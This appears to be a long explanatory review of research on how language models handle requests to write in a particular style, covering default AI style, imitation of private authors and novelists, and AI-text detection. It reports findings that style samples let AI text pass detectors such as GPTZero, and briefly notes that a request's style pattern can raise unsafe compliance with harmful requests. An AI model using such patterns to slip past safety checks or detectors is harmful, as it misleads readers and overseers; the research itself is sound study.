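# How language models respond to requests for a particular writing style: effects on detection, evaluation, misuse and safety

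## What a style request is and how its effects are measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people use them for emails, essays, reports and fiction. Many users care about how the text sounds as well as what it covers, so they ask for a formal letter or a friendlier reply, or paste in some of their own writing and ask for more like it. A *style request* is any request that a model write in a specified style. Researchers study style requests because changing the style can also affect other things, such as who appears to have written the text, whether software recognises it as machine-written, how graders score it and how safely the model behaves.

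### Style, content and the two kinds of request

Style is the way a text conveys its content, through word choice, sentence length and structure, punctuation, layout and formality. For example, "the house that the contractors built" and "the house that was built by the contractors" have the same content but differ in style. Both phrases come from *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026), which studies how models choose between such alternatives.

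Style and content are hard to separate in practice, because a person's usual topics are part of what makes their writing recognisable. Experimenters therefore try to keep the content constant. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave models a summary of a real text and had them write the text afresh, so that style was the main thing that could differ. Clark and colleagues machine-translated AI-written sentences into Japanese and back, which changes the wording but roughly keeps the meaning, and then checked which features had become rarer.

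A style request can be a *style instruction*, which describes the style in words, or a *style demonstration*, which puts samples of writing into the prompt. Microsoft's *Ask Copilot to make email drafts sound like you* gives an example of an instruction for its email program, Outlook: "Keep emails short and direct, with bullet points where they make sense." For a demonstration, a user might paste in three thank-you notes and ask for a fourth. Researchers call a prompt with k samples *k-shot*, so this one is three-shot, and a prompt without samples is *zero-shot*. An instruction only works if the user can describe the style, and most people would struggle to describe their own.

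Ordinary writing tools now include both. Gmail has buttons marked "Formalize" and "Friendly", and Google's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026) announced in May that drafts can also match the tone and style of the user's earlier emails. Google says this matching works only for drafts in English. Grammarly's *Introducing voice features* describes a "voice profile" that the software builds from a user's writing and keeps updating, with one profile for messages and another for documents. Both products collect the samples automatically, so the user need not pick any. OpenAI suggests that marketing staff use style samples to get campaign copy in their brand's voice. Anthropic let users of Claude create a custom style by uploading samples or describing what they wanted. According to Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills*, those custom styles become "skills", which a user switches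 on with a typed command, and most of the ready-made styles disappear.

### Why a prompt can change the style

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given all the tokens so far:

P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The program then picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The prompt is part of "all the tokens so far", so a style request in it changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow. For example, with invented numbers, a model asked only for an email might give "Dear" a probability of 0.7 as the first word and "Hey" 0.1. If the prompt also included three samples that open with "Hey", the probabilities might be 0.1 and 0.8. Once the program picks "Hey", that word also becomes part of the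 context and makes contractions and short sentences more likely later in the email.

The samples have this effect because of *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large amount of mostly human text. A text that starts out chatty generally stays chatty, so a model has to be sensitive to style to predict it well. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, describe a sample as a way of finding the place in the model's internal space where a given style lies. Unlike *fine-tuning*, which is further training on chosen texts, giving a model samples doesn't change its weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour.

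A model fresh from pretraining is a *base model*. Before offering it to the public, companies usually put it through *instruction tuning*, which is training on examples of requests and good answers. They often add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that a program verifies as correct, as in mathematics and coding. This later training shifts the model's probabilities whatever the prompt. Milička and colleagues noticed the difference while preparing their test. Given the first part of a text, base models continued it, whereas instruction-tuned models tended to treat it as a problem to solve, and would summarise it, rate it or answer questions in it unless instructed to continue.

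Language models tend strongly to write in a recognisable way when nobody asks for a particular style. Traces of this *default style* remain when a model is asked to write in another style.

### Evidence for a default style

The most direct evidence comes from *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025). The researchers took 12,000 human texts, including academic articles, news, fiction, blogs, speech and television scripts, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave the first passage to six models and asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small and a large Llama 3 model from Meta. The researchers then compared each continuation with the second human passage,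 using only the 8,290 texts for which every model had given a usable answer.

They compared the texts by counting 66 features of grammar and vocabulary that the linguist Douglas Biber had devised to tell kinds of writing apart. GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. (Their example has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows.") It used nominalisations, nouns such as "development" that derive from verbs or adjectives, at 2.1 times the human rate. The gap was much larger for some individual words. "Tapestry" appeared at 155 times the human rate and in 23% of GPT-4o's texts, whatever the genre.

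The Llama base models stayed near human rates on most features, while the instruction-tuned versions shifted towards the same dense, noun-heavy prose as GPT-4o. Model size made little difference. Each pair of Llama models shares its pretraining, so the contrast suggests that this default style comes from the later training. The inference is less direct for GPT-4o because OpenAI has not released an untuned version to compare. The default persisted even though every model in this experiment was given both a style demonstration and a style instruction.

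Milička and colleagues applied a similar design to 16 models, using broader dimensions that Biber built from his features, such as how "involved" or "informational" a text is. They divided each model's average shift by the ordinary variation between two halves of the same human text. The base version of Llama 3.1 did best in English, with a shift about as large as the difference between the human halves. Most models shifted towards informational prose. But base models did not always do best. GPT-3.5 Turbo, run in a mode close to a base model's, did very badly when the researchers turned off the randomness in its output. No model matched Czech texts as closely as the best ones matched English texts. A company's standing instructions also affect a model's style. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote quite differently with the long hidden prompt that ChatGPT had used than with a short prompt.

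These models are old, and the features of the default style have since changed more than its strength. Clark and colleagues tested nine models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. All nine used more rare word sequences than human writers did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one. In the open Olmo family, whose training stages are available separately, the excess of rare sequences grew from the base model to the instruction-tuned model to the reasoning model. The trend can reverse, as Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of hard-to-read features.

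Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code favours compressed language, because a correct answer earns the reward whether or not a person finds it readable. To test this, they trained a small model to turn structured data into sentences and penalised length. The model came to prefer the shorter of two equivalent constructions, sometimes even for constructions absent from its training. This shows that pressure to be brief can change a model's grammar, but it is still a guess that this happened in the large commercial models.

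Default styles also differ between models. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) had six models imitate people who had written reviews, then plotted the texts by similarity. Each model's texts formed their own cluster, and those of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were closer to the human texts than those of the other four. The plot used t-SNE, which reliably shows which texts group together but is much less reliable for the distances between groups. A model's default style can also affect text it is only asked to edit. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models told to make only minimal edits to people's essays still cut pronouns by 31 to 56%, while human revisers typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5%.

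Fine-tuning may get a model to match a style when prompting does not. Reinhart's annotated bibliography, *LLM style* (2026), describes an experiment in which Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko fine-tuned models on a collection of tweets. This removed most of the difference between the models' output and human tweets in Biber's linguistic features.

### The measures

*Authorship attribution* means deciding which of several candidate authors wrote a text. If a program gives Anna a score of 0.5, Ben 0.3 and Carla 0.2, it attributes the text to Anna. When there are many candidates, researchers often report top-5 accuracy, the share of texts whose true author is among the five highest-scoring candidates. With 50 candidates, random guessing would give a top-5 accuracy of 10%.

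*Authorship verification* means deciding whether a text has the same author as another text or a set of known texts. A program might score each pair from 0 to 1 and label pairs above 0.5 "same author". If 90 of 100 imitations get this label when paired with genuine texts, the imitations have a 90% success rate. A program that gave every pair this label would report 100%, so a high success rate is weak evidence of good imitation unless the program also rejects pairs of texts by different people.

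*Perplexity* measures how poorly a given language model predicts a text. It is the inverse of the probability the model gives each token, averaged geometrically over the text. For four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. This is the same as if each token had been picked from 2.8 equally likely ones. If the last token is an odd word with probability 1/64, the perplexity doubles to about 5.7. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity because language models produce it by choosing likely tokens, but the result depends on which model does the measuring. Clark and colleagues used a simple model that predicts each word from the two before it, and found that recent AI text had higher perplexity than its own back-translated paraphrases.

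An *AI-text detector* is a system that judges whether a person or a model wrote a text. Some detectors are trained on texts of known origin, while a *training-free detector* applies a fixed statistic, such as perplexity. Most detectors produce a score, and *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate AI texts from human ones. It is the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human text. If two AI texts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two human texts score 0.6 and 0.2, the AI text scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Random guessing gives 50%. If a style request lowers the AI scores to 0.5 and 0.1, the AI text scores higher in only one pair, and the AUROC falls to 25%. An AUROC below 50% means that the detector tends to score human texts higher than AI texts. Reversing its verdicts would make it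 useful again, but only to someone who knew that the AI texts came from such a request.

Unlike AUROC, the *false-positive rate* depends on where the user draws the line between "human" and "AI". It is the share of human texts that a detector wrongly labels as AI-written. If a detector flags 4 out of 200 essays that students wrote themselves, the rate is 2%. Even a low rate can produce many false accusations when most texts are human. Reinhart and colleagues built a classifier to study style rather than to detect AI use, and it mistook 9.8% of human texts for AI and 4.2% of AI texts for human. At those rates, if 50 out of 1,000 essays were AI-written, the classifier would flag about 48 of the AI essays and 93 of the human ones, so about two thirds of the flagged essays would be human-written.

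### Why the measures can disagree

A text can be attributed to a particular person and still be easy to detect as machine-written. Suppose Anna's sentences average 12 words and Ben's average 20, and both use about 15 nominalisations per thousand words. A model imitating Anna writes 13-word sentences with 32 nominalisations per thousand. An attribution program built only to separate Anna from Ben relies on sentence length, since their nominalisation rates are the same, and it picks Anna. A detector flags the text as AI-written because of its nominalisations. The two results don't conflict, because attribution picks the closest candidate, however poor the match, and has no option for "none of these".

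Topic can widen the gap between resembling an author and passing as human. If Anna is the only candidate who writes about shipping, an attribution program will probably assign her a text about shipping, whatever its style. Wang and colleagues found an extreme case of this gap when they had GPT-4o imitate journalists from five samples each. Attribution programs put the right author in their top five for 86.6% of the imitated news articles, and verification programs accepted 95.3%, but the commercial detector GPTZero classified only 0.08% as human. A high likeness score is therefore poor evidence that a text will escape detection. Escaping detection is also poor evidence of likeness, because a text can read as human without resembling any particular writer.

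### Four questions about style requests

Experiments on style requests address four questions, including likeness and detection. Likeness is whether the text passes as the work of the person whose style the user asked for, such as a novelist, a blogger or a private correspondent. Detection is whether software and human readers can still tell that a model wrote it.

A third is scoring. Developers often use an *AI judge*, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers, in place of human graders. A style request may raise or lower an answer's score even if the content stays the same.

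The last is safety, which here includes accuracy. A request for a warm tone or a very short answer might make a model less truthful. A harmful request might also succeed more often because of its *style pattern*, the words that set the answer's form rather than its subject, such as "create a list of". Researchers count cases of *unsafe compliance*, in which the model gives the harmful help. If it does so for 12 of 100 harmful requests, the unsafe compliance rate is 12%. Some papers call this the attack success rate.

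## Five samples from an ordinary person's writing

Pretraining data usually contain a lot of text by and about a famous writer, so the name alone can shift a model towards that writer's style. They contain little text by most private people, so someone who wants a model to write emails the way they do has to supply samples. Wang and colleagues measured how well this works, using six models and more than 40,000 texts from each.

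### The experiment with 400 authors

The texts came from four public collections: emails by 150 employees of the energy company Enron, news articles by 50 Reuters journalists, and posts by 100 bloggers and 100 Reddit users. They averaged a little over 300 words, except for the news articles, which averaged 584.

The researchers split each author's texts into two halves. GPT-4.1 summarized each text in the second half. The model under test then received each summary along with five texts picked at random from the first half, and had to write a new text that covered the summary in the author's style. Every imitation therefore shares its topic with a real text by the same person.

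The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, all from 2024 or early 2025. As a baseline, all but DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick also wrote zero-shot, from the summary alone. The five-shot prompt told the models to imitate the author closely, while the zero-shot prompt contained no style instruction, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the samples and the instruction.

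Wang and colleagues scored the results in four ways. An attribution program trained on the authors' real texts ranked the candidate authors for each imitation. A verification program compared each imitation with the human-written original that had been summarized and predicted whether one person had written both. To measure style explicitly, they built a profile of each author from counts of word types, punctuation and grammar, and calculated how far each imitation was from it, allowing for how much the author's own texts vary. GPTZero classified each text as written by a human or an AI.

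They first ran all four measures on the authors' real texts to see what a perfect imitation would score. The attribution program ranked the right author in its top five for 80 to 96% of these texts, depending on the collection. The verification program classified 88 to 91% of pairs correctly. From 69 to 82% of the texts were closer to their own author's profile than to anyone else's, and GPTZero classified at least 99% of them as human.

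### What the samples changed

The table gives the top-5 attribution accuracy for GPT-4o, with the score for random guessing and the score for the authors' real texts.

| Kind of text | Candidate authors | Guessing | No samples | Five samples | Real texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 50 | 10% | 83.9% | 86.6% | 94.9% |
| Emails | 150 | 3.3% | 28.6% | 59.7% | 79.8% |
| Blogs | 100 | 5% | 17.2% | 39.4% | 95.5% |
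| Reddit | 100 | 5% | 18.8% | 27.1% | 89.7% |

The samples helped everywhere, but by very different amounts. They closed about 60% of the gap between GPT-4o's zero-shot score and the score for real emails, but only about 12% of the corresponding gap on Reddit. The other models followed the same pattern, although Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better on informal writing, with 44.3% on blogs and 35.6% on Reddit.

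With five samples, the verification program also accepted more of GPT-4o's imitations: 96.2% of emails (up from 85.0% without samples), 63.7% of Reddit posts (up from 56.7%) and 19.4% of blog posts (up from 8.2%). Imitations written with samples were closer to the author's style profile than those written without, but not as close as the author's real texts.

GPTZero's results changed most. It labelled 1.9% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's zero-shot emails as human, and 54.3% of those written from samples. For GPT-4o's emails, the share rose from 0.1% to 16.9%. For news articles, the share stayed near zero in both conditions for GPT-4o but rose from 0.2% to 31.4% for Gemma 3.

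### Whether the models "still struggle"

Wang and colleagues say in their paper's subtitle that models "still struggle" to imitate everyday authors. They concluded more specifically that models can approximate a person's style in news and email but have trouble with blogs and forums. The claim about blogs and forums is better supported.

On emails, the verification program accepted 85% of texts by a model that had seen nothing the author wrote, probably because of topic. Two emails by one Enron employee often concern the same projects and colleagues, more often than emails by two different employees do. A program trained on such pairs can do well by checking whether the topics match, and here they always did, because each imitation was written from a summary of the email it was compared with. Attribution has a similar problem with news, since journalists tend to keep to one area, and GPT-4o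 reached 83.9% without samples. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their attribution programs respond to content as well as style. Most of GPT-4o's apparent success with journalists therefore has little to do with imitating them, since the samples added only about three points to its attribution score on news and two to its verification score.

The blog posts also shared their topics with the originals, yet the verification program rejected four out of five of GPT-4o's imitations. When both posts were by the same real blogger, it accepted at least about 78% of pairs. That is the rate if all its mistakes were rejections of same-author pairs, since it judged 91.4% of human blog pairs correctly and 40% of the pairs in these tests had the same author. So GPT-4o's imitations matched the bloggers' writing much less well than the bloggers' own posts did. GPT-4o's impersonations also failed forensic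 tests in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026), which used other methods.

The paper's other general claim is that the imitations remain easy to detect, but this depends heavily on the model. GPTZero was about three times as likely to label an email human when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote it as when GPT-4o did. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPTZero's developers have tuned it to OpenAI's models. If so, the difference may be due more to GPTZero than to the two models' skill.

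### More samples, and different ones

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of samples, trying 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick on a subset of the writers. Each larger set included the smaller one, so that a lucky choice of samples couldn't explain a difference. None of the four measures changed much.

The choice of samples seems to matter more than the number. When Wang and colleagues replaced the random samples with samples on the same topic as the new text, top-5 attribution fell from 69.3% to 36.0% on emails and from 35.4% to 16.6% on Reddit, averaged over the three models. They suspect that samples on one topic show less of a person's range. The result also limits the topic explanation above, because an attribution program that responded only to subject matter should have scored these imitations at least as high as the earlier ones. The explicit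 style measure hardly changed, with the share of imitated emails closest to the right author's profile going from 72.1% to 70.0%.

In *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*, Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with newer models. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano four samples of a user's writing and asked for an abstract, a product review or a Reddit post. The samples most relevant to the task beat random samples by the same user in all 27 comparisons (three models, three kinds of text and three scores). But all three scores measure overlap with the words the user actually wrote, and a relevant sample is likely to contain some of those words. Relevant samples may therefore help a model reproduce what a person would have written about a subject without making the text sound more like that person. This is only a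 guess, because the two experiments differ in so many ways.

Patel and colleagues also tried replacing the samples with a description. A model read the samples and filled in a profile covering 28 aspects of style, such as hedging, sentence length and typical openings. Writing from the profile alone did worse in all 27 comparisons. The profile helped when the model also had the samples and used the profile to revise its draft.

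### Half an essay

Jemama and Kumar (2025) reported almost perfect imitation in *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, which came out in the same month as Wang and colleagues' paper. They used academic essays and built their own verification program, and the way that program works explains much of the difference between the two papers' results.

The program turns each text into a list of numbers. Most of these record how often the text uses each of 10,000 common character sequences, three to five characters long, with more weight on sequences that occur in few texts. The other 384 come from a small language model and form an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. To compare two texts, the program calculates the distance between their lists. A small distance means the texts are alike.

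The program then needs a rule for how small is small enough. Jemama and Kumar calculated the distances for 50,000 same-author pairs and 50,000 different-author pairs. For a new pair at distance d, the program works out two shares:

- S, the share of the known same-author pairs that are further apart than d
- D, the share of the known different-author pairs that are closer together than d

If S is larger than D, the program decides that one person wrote both texts.

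Here is an example with ten invented distances of each kind. The same-author distances are 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.26, 0.28, 0.32, 0.40 and 0.50. The different-author distances are 0.45, 0.52, 0.58, 0.61, 0.64, 0.66, 0.70, 0.73, 0.78 and 0.83. Suppose an imitation is 0.37 from the real essay. Two of the ten same-author pairs are further apart than that, so S is 0.2. No different-author pair is closer, so D is 0, and the program outputs "same author". For an imitation at 0.55, S is 0 and D is 0.2, so it outputs "different authors".

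As d grows, S can only fall and D can only rise, so the rule works as a single cutoff where the two cross. An imitation can pass easily without being very close to the real essay. At 0.37, for example, it is further from the essay than eight of the ten same-author pairs are from each other. The program's confidence score doesn't reflect this distance. Jemama and Kumar define the score as the difference between S and D divided by the larger of the two, which at 0.37 is 0.2 divided by 0.2, or 100%.

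They tested five open models under four conditions, with 1,000 authors for each model and condition. In the condition they call zero-shot, the model received no writing samples but received a statistical profile of the author, including punctuation ratios and common word pairs, and wrote on any topic. In the one-shot condition it received the author's longest paragraph, and in the few-shot condition the two longest, with an instruction to choose a different topic. In the completion condition it received the first half of an essay and continued it. The table shows how often the program judged the output to be the author's own.

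| What the model received | Mixtral 8x7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 6% | 5.3% | 3.1% | 6.9% | 4.2% |
| One paragraph | 74% | 94.7% | 89.9% | 78.2% | 67.6% |
| Two paragraphs | 91% | 100% | 96.6% | 95% | 98.8% |
| Half an essay | 100% | 99% | 96.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The prompt made far more difference than the model. Within the Qwen family, the smaller model even beat the larger one in every condition. The headline figure of 99.9% comes from the half-essay condition, where three of the five models reached it. (The text of the paper has four, but its table has three.)

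### What half an essay gives away

The half-essay result is weak evidence of imitation because Jemama and Kumar made each same-author pair from the first 500 and last 500 words of one essay. The two excerpts therefore share a topic, which two different essays usually don't. If an essay is about the Thames Barrier, both ends will contain "Thames", "flood" and "barrier", and the character sequences in those words make the two ends more similar. The embedding adds to the problem, because *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* uses the same embedding model to measure whether two texts are about the same thing.

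The program may therefore have learned to recognise when two passages come from the same essay. A model that continues an essay about the Thames Barrier will stay on that topic, so it will probably pass even if it hasn't picked up the student's style. A fairer test would compare the continuation with a different essay by the same student. It would also help to have another person continue the essay and see whether the program rejects the result.

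In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) measured how much a small piece of the original post helps a model imitate its writer. A model wrote blog posts without any samples of the blogger's writing, and a second model judged whether the blogger could have written them. The judge accepted 22% of the posts when the prompt contained a neutral summary of the real post, and 50% when it contained the real post's first sentence instead. The judge was poor, accepting only 30% of the bloggers' own posts. Still, a single sentence more than doubled the acceptance rate, and Jemama and Kumar's models had half an essay. A first sentence carries some of the writer's style as well as the topic, so Sawant's result doesn't separate their effects.

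The profile-only results are also what one would expect if both verification programs relied heavily on topic. Wang and colleagues' zero-shot models were given the topic but not the author's style, and the program accepted 85% of their emails. Jemama and Kumar's profile-only models were given a description of the style but not the topic, and fewer than 7% of their essays passed. However, the two studies used different programs and different kinds of text. The profile may also have been a poor way to convey a style, as Patel and colleagues found with their much fuller profile.

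The one- and two-paragraph conditions are better evidence of imitation, because the models were told to change the topic and between 68 and 100% of their essays still passed. But Jemama and Kumar don't report whether the models changed the topic, or how much wording they reused from the paragraphs. An essay on a related topic could share much of its vocabulary with the original.

The program was also less accurate on a second collection, of more conversational essays. On the original collection, it judged 97.5% of human pairs correctly. Jemama and Kumar report 94.5% for the second, but the counts in their table add up to 8,538 correct answers out of 10,000, or 85.4%. Most of the errors were same-author pairs that the program judged to be by different people.

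### Why a close match can still be predictable

Jemama and Kumar also measured the essays' perplexity using GPT-2, a model from 2019. Human essays averaged 29.5 and the models' essays 15.2 (16.07 elsewhere in the paper), which means that GPT-2 gave each token in the models' essays roughly twice the probability it gave tokens in the human essays. About 90% of the models' essays scored 20 or lower, compared with about 15% of the human essays. A detector with its cutoff at 20 would flag most of the AI text, but it would also flag about one in seven essays that students had written unaided.

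These essays could match a student's style and still be predictable because the verification program and perplexity measure different things. The program counts how often features occur in a whole text, while perplexity depends on how predictable each word is, given the words before it. Suppose a student likes to end paragraphs with a very short sentence, such as "The goats disagreed." A model can copy the habit, with the same number of short sentences at the same length, and write "The plan failed." Counts of sentence length and punctuation would be the same, but GPT-2 would assign a much lower probability to the student's sentence. Samples change which tokens are likely, but the program that generates the text still mostly picks likely ones.

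With two sample paragraphs instead of one, Llama 4 Scout's essays matched the author's style better but were also easier to predict. The share that passed as the author's rose from 67.6% to 98.8%, while average perplexity fell from 19.9 to 15.2. Llama 3.3 changed in the same direction, but by less. The two measures are still partly related, because the profile-only essays had both the worst match and the lowest perplexity (8.9 for Llama 3.3 and 10.5 for Llama 4 Scout).

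Jemama and Kumar give no separate perplexity for the half-essay continuations, so these texts, which had the highest match scores, might be more or less predictable than the average of 15.2. Clark and colleagues found that models from 2026 use more rare word sequences than human writers do, so the perplexity gap measured in older models may not hold for newer ones.

### Newer models

Two experiments from 2026 tested Wang and colleagues' conclusion more strictly. Both used LUAR, a program trained on Reddit posts to produce similar lists of numbers for texts by the same author, even when the topics differ.

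In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, six models imitated 100 Amazon reviewers. Each model saw three of a person's reviews and then reviewed a different kind of product, so a shared topic could not help much. The researchers found the distance that best separated pairs of human reviews by one person from pairs by two people. They used it as a cutoff and counted how many imitations were close enough to the person's real reviews to count as the same person's writing.

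Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5% of attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5%. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. On average, GPT-5.2's imitations were further from the reviewer being imitated (0.45) than human reviewers were from each other (0.37).

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With a simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences taken word for word from the samples, while the reviewers repeated only 58 sentences between their own two sets of reviews. Telling Gemini not to copy reduced its total only to 690. A person who wants help with a new review would hardly call this writing in their style, although an automated text comparison might attribute it to them.

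The models were better at imitating a person whose own reviews were similar to one another, and this relationship was clear for five of the six models. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference. The researchers picked the 100 most consistent reviewers out of 2,144, so the models would probably do worse with people chosen at random.

Sawant had Qwen 3 32B, an open model from 2025, imitate 50 bloggers from the collection that Wang and colleagues had used. On LUAR's scale, posts by the same blogger had an average similarity of 0.756, and posts by two unrelated bloggers 0.626. Qwen's posts scored 0.484 against the target blogger without samples and 0.508 with five. The samples helped slightly, but the imitations were still less like the target blogger's posts than a stranger's posts were.

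Sawant answers the objection that LUAR might give low scores to all AI-written text by showing that its scores still depended on which blogger a post was meant to imitate. When he compared Qwen's posts with one another, a pair aimed at the same blogger scored higher than a pair aimed at different bloggers 91.8% of the time. This shows that the samples left some trace of the author in the posts. Qwen's own style could still have lowered every score, and Sawant thinks it did. If he is right, five samples move the text toward the blogger's style but leave most of the default style in place.

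### People who edit an AI draft themselves

People can edit a model's ordinary draft into their own style instead of asking the model to write in it. Baumler, Bao and colleagues tested this in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (ACL 2026), a preregistered study whose hypotheses they published before collecting the data.

The analysis covers 81 people. Each chose six writing tasks for which a personal style would matter to them, such as wedding vows, an apology or a condolence letter. They wrote some of these texts alone. For the others, they listed what they wanted to say, received a draft of about 150 words from OpenAI's o4-mini, and edited it until it sounded like them. The researchers used LUAR to compare the drafts, the edited versions and the texts people wrote alone.

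Editing partly worked. It moved the drafts about 0.55 standard deviations closer to the person's unaided writing. The texts moved towards that person's style more than towards other people's, so participants had done more than make them sound generally human. Some participants changed "cozy" to "comfortable" or switched to British spelling. One shortened a flowery line about a spirit of boundless generosity to "an amazing man". Other participants put clichés in.

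The edited texts were still much closer to AI-written text than to the person's unaided writing, with a difference of 1.43 standard deviations. Although participants removed different things, they left in many of the same ones, and their edited texts were more like each other's than like their own unaided writing.

*Beating the Style Detector* (Maier, Zaiss and Bayer, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, writing from scratch with one sample of the person's work, closed 71 to 75% of the style gap between the o4-mini drafts and the person's own writing. Human editing closed 24%, though the participants had a different task, since they were editing a generic draft. The models' results look far better than those for the Amazon reviewers, but the models were newer and the measure was easier, because a model can close most of an average gap and still miss a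 cutoff that separates one person's writing from another's.

The participants did not notice the remaining gap, and rated their edited texts as just as representative of their style as the ones they had written alone. Their ratings correlated only weakly with LUAR's scores (0.24). Baumler and colleagues suggest that people may overlook traces of AI style, or that LUAR may pick up features people don't consider part of their style. LUAR's scores may also slightly understate how well the edited texts matched each person's style. Each person had only two unaided texts for comparison, and those were for different tasks, so a condolence letter might be compared with wedding vows.

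Nobody received these letters, and the study did not include readers who knew the writers and might have noticed what the writers missed. When asked how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 of the 81 participants chose to edit an AI draft, 20 to write alone and 3 to use the AI draft unchanged.

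## Imitating published novelists by prompt and by fine-tuning

Published novelists, unlike most private people, have written enough text to fine-tune a model on. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked readers to compare AI imitations of well-known authors with imitations by trained human writers. Some of the AI imitations came from a model prompted with samples of the author's writing, and others from a model fine-tuned on the author's books.

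### How the comparison worked

Five doctoral students in English literature helped choose 50 authors, including Ernest Hemingway, Virginia Woolf, Haruki Murakami and Han Kang. They picked 20 sample passages by each author and described the author's style. The task was to write up to 450 words in that style from a summary of what happens in one real passage, without seeing the passage.

Three human writers did this for each author. The writers came from a group of 28 at leading American Master of Fine Arts programs in creative writing. They earned $75 per passage and had no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote one passage per author, using the same samples, style description and summary. This gave 150 pairs, each with one human and one AI passage.

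For the fine-tuning condition, the researchers bought the e-books of 30 living authors from the list and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described the content of each passage. The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn these descriptions back into the author's text, leaving the real passage used in the test out of the training data. Each fine-tuned model wrote one passage, and the researchers paired it with each of the three human imitations of that author, for 90 pairs in total.

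The 28 writers also served as expert readers, though they never judged their own work. Another 516 readers with college degrees came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Nobody knew which passages were AI-written. Readers judged quality by choosing the better-written passage in each pair. They judged style by choosing the imitation that was closer in style and voice to the author's real passage.

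### What the readers preferred

The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage, with the paper's odds ratios in brackets. The figures for prompted AI are averages over the three models.

| Readers | Judging | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Style | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| Experts | Quality | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| General readers | Style | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |
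| General readers | Quality | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI and one below 1 favours the human writers. Experts made 270 style judgments about the fine-tuned passages and chose the AI in 200 of them. The odds of choosing the AI passage were 200 to 70, or 2.86, and the odds of choosing the human one were 70 to 200, or 0.35. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or about 8.16. The paper calls this an "8-fold preference", which is easy to misread because experts chose the AI passage only 2.86 times as often as the human one. In a choice between two passages, this kind of odds ratio is the square of how many times as often one was chosen as the other.

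Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference on both questions, but much more clearly for style. On quality, the 95% confidence interval for their 58% runs from 52 to 64%, so they may have had only a slight preference for the AI. Part of the change could also come from comparing three prompted models with one fine-tuned model. But the change is just as large for GPT-4o alone, which went from 32 to 74% on style and from 19 to 58% on quality. (The prompted figures cover all 50 authors and the fine-tuned ones only 30.)

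General readers liked the prompted AI's writing far more than the experts did, but they hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.26, compared with 0.41 to 0.67 for the experts, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A 57% preference among general readers is therefore a poor guide to what any one of them will like.

In its imitation of a scene by Junot Díaz about a man whose fiancée discovers his affairs, Gemini described her tears as "a torrent that mirrored the storm inside you". All three expert readers preferred a human imitation, and their written reasons included complaints about sentimentality and overwrought metaphors. But all three preferred the fine-tuned model's version to the same human imitation. They liked its gossipy energy and Spanish slang, and one pointed out that, like Díaz, it left the couple's feelings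 unstated.

### What fine-tuning changes

For each pair of description and real passage, the program that does the fine-tuning calculates how much probability the model gives to each token the author actually used. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the *loss*, which is high when those probabilities are low:

loss = −[log P(token 1 | description) + log P(token 2 | description, token 1) + …]

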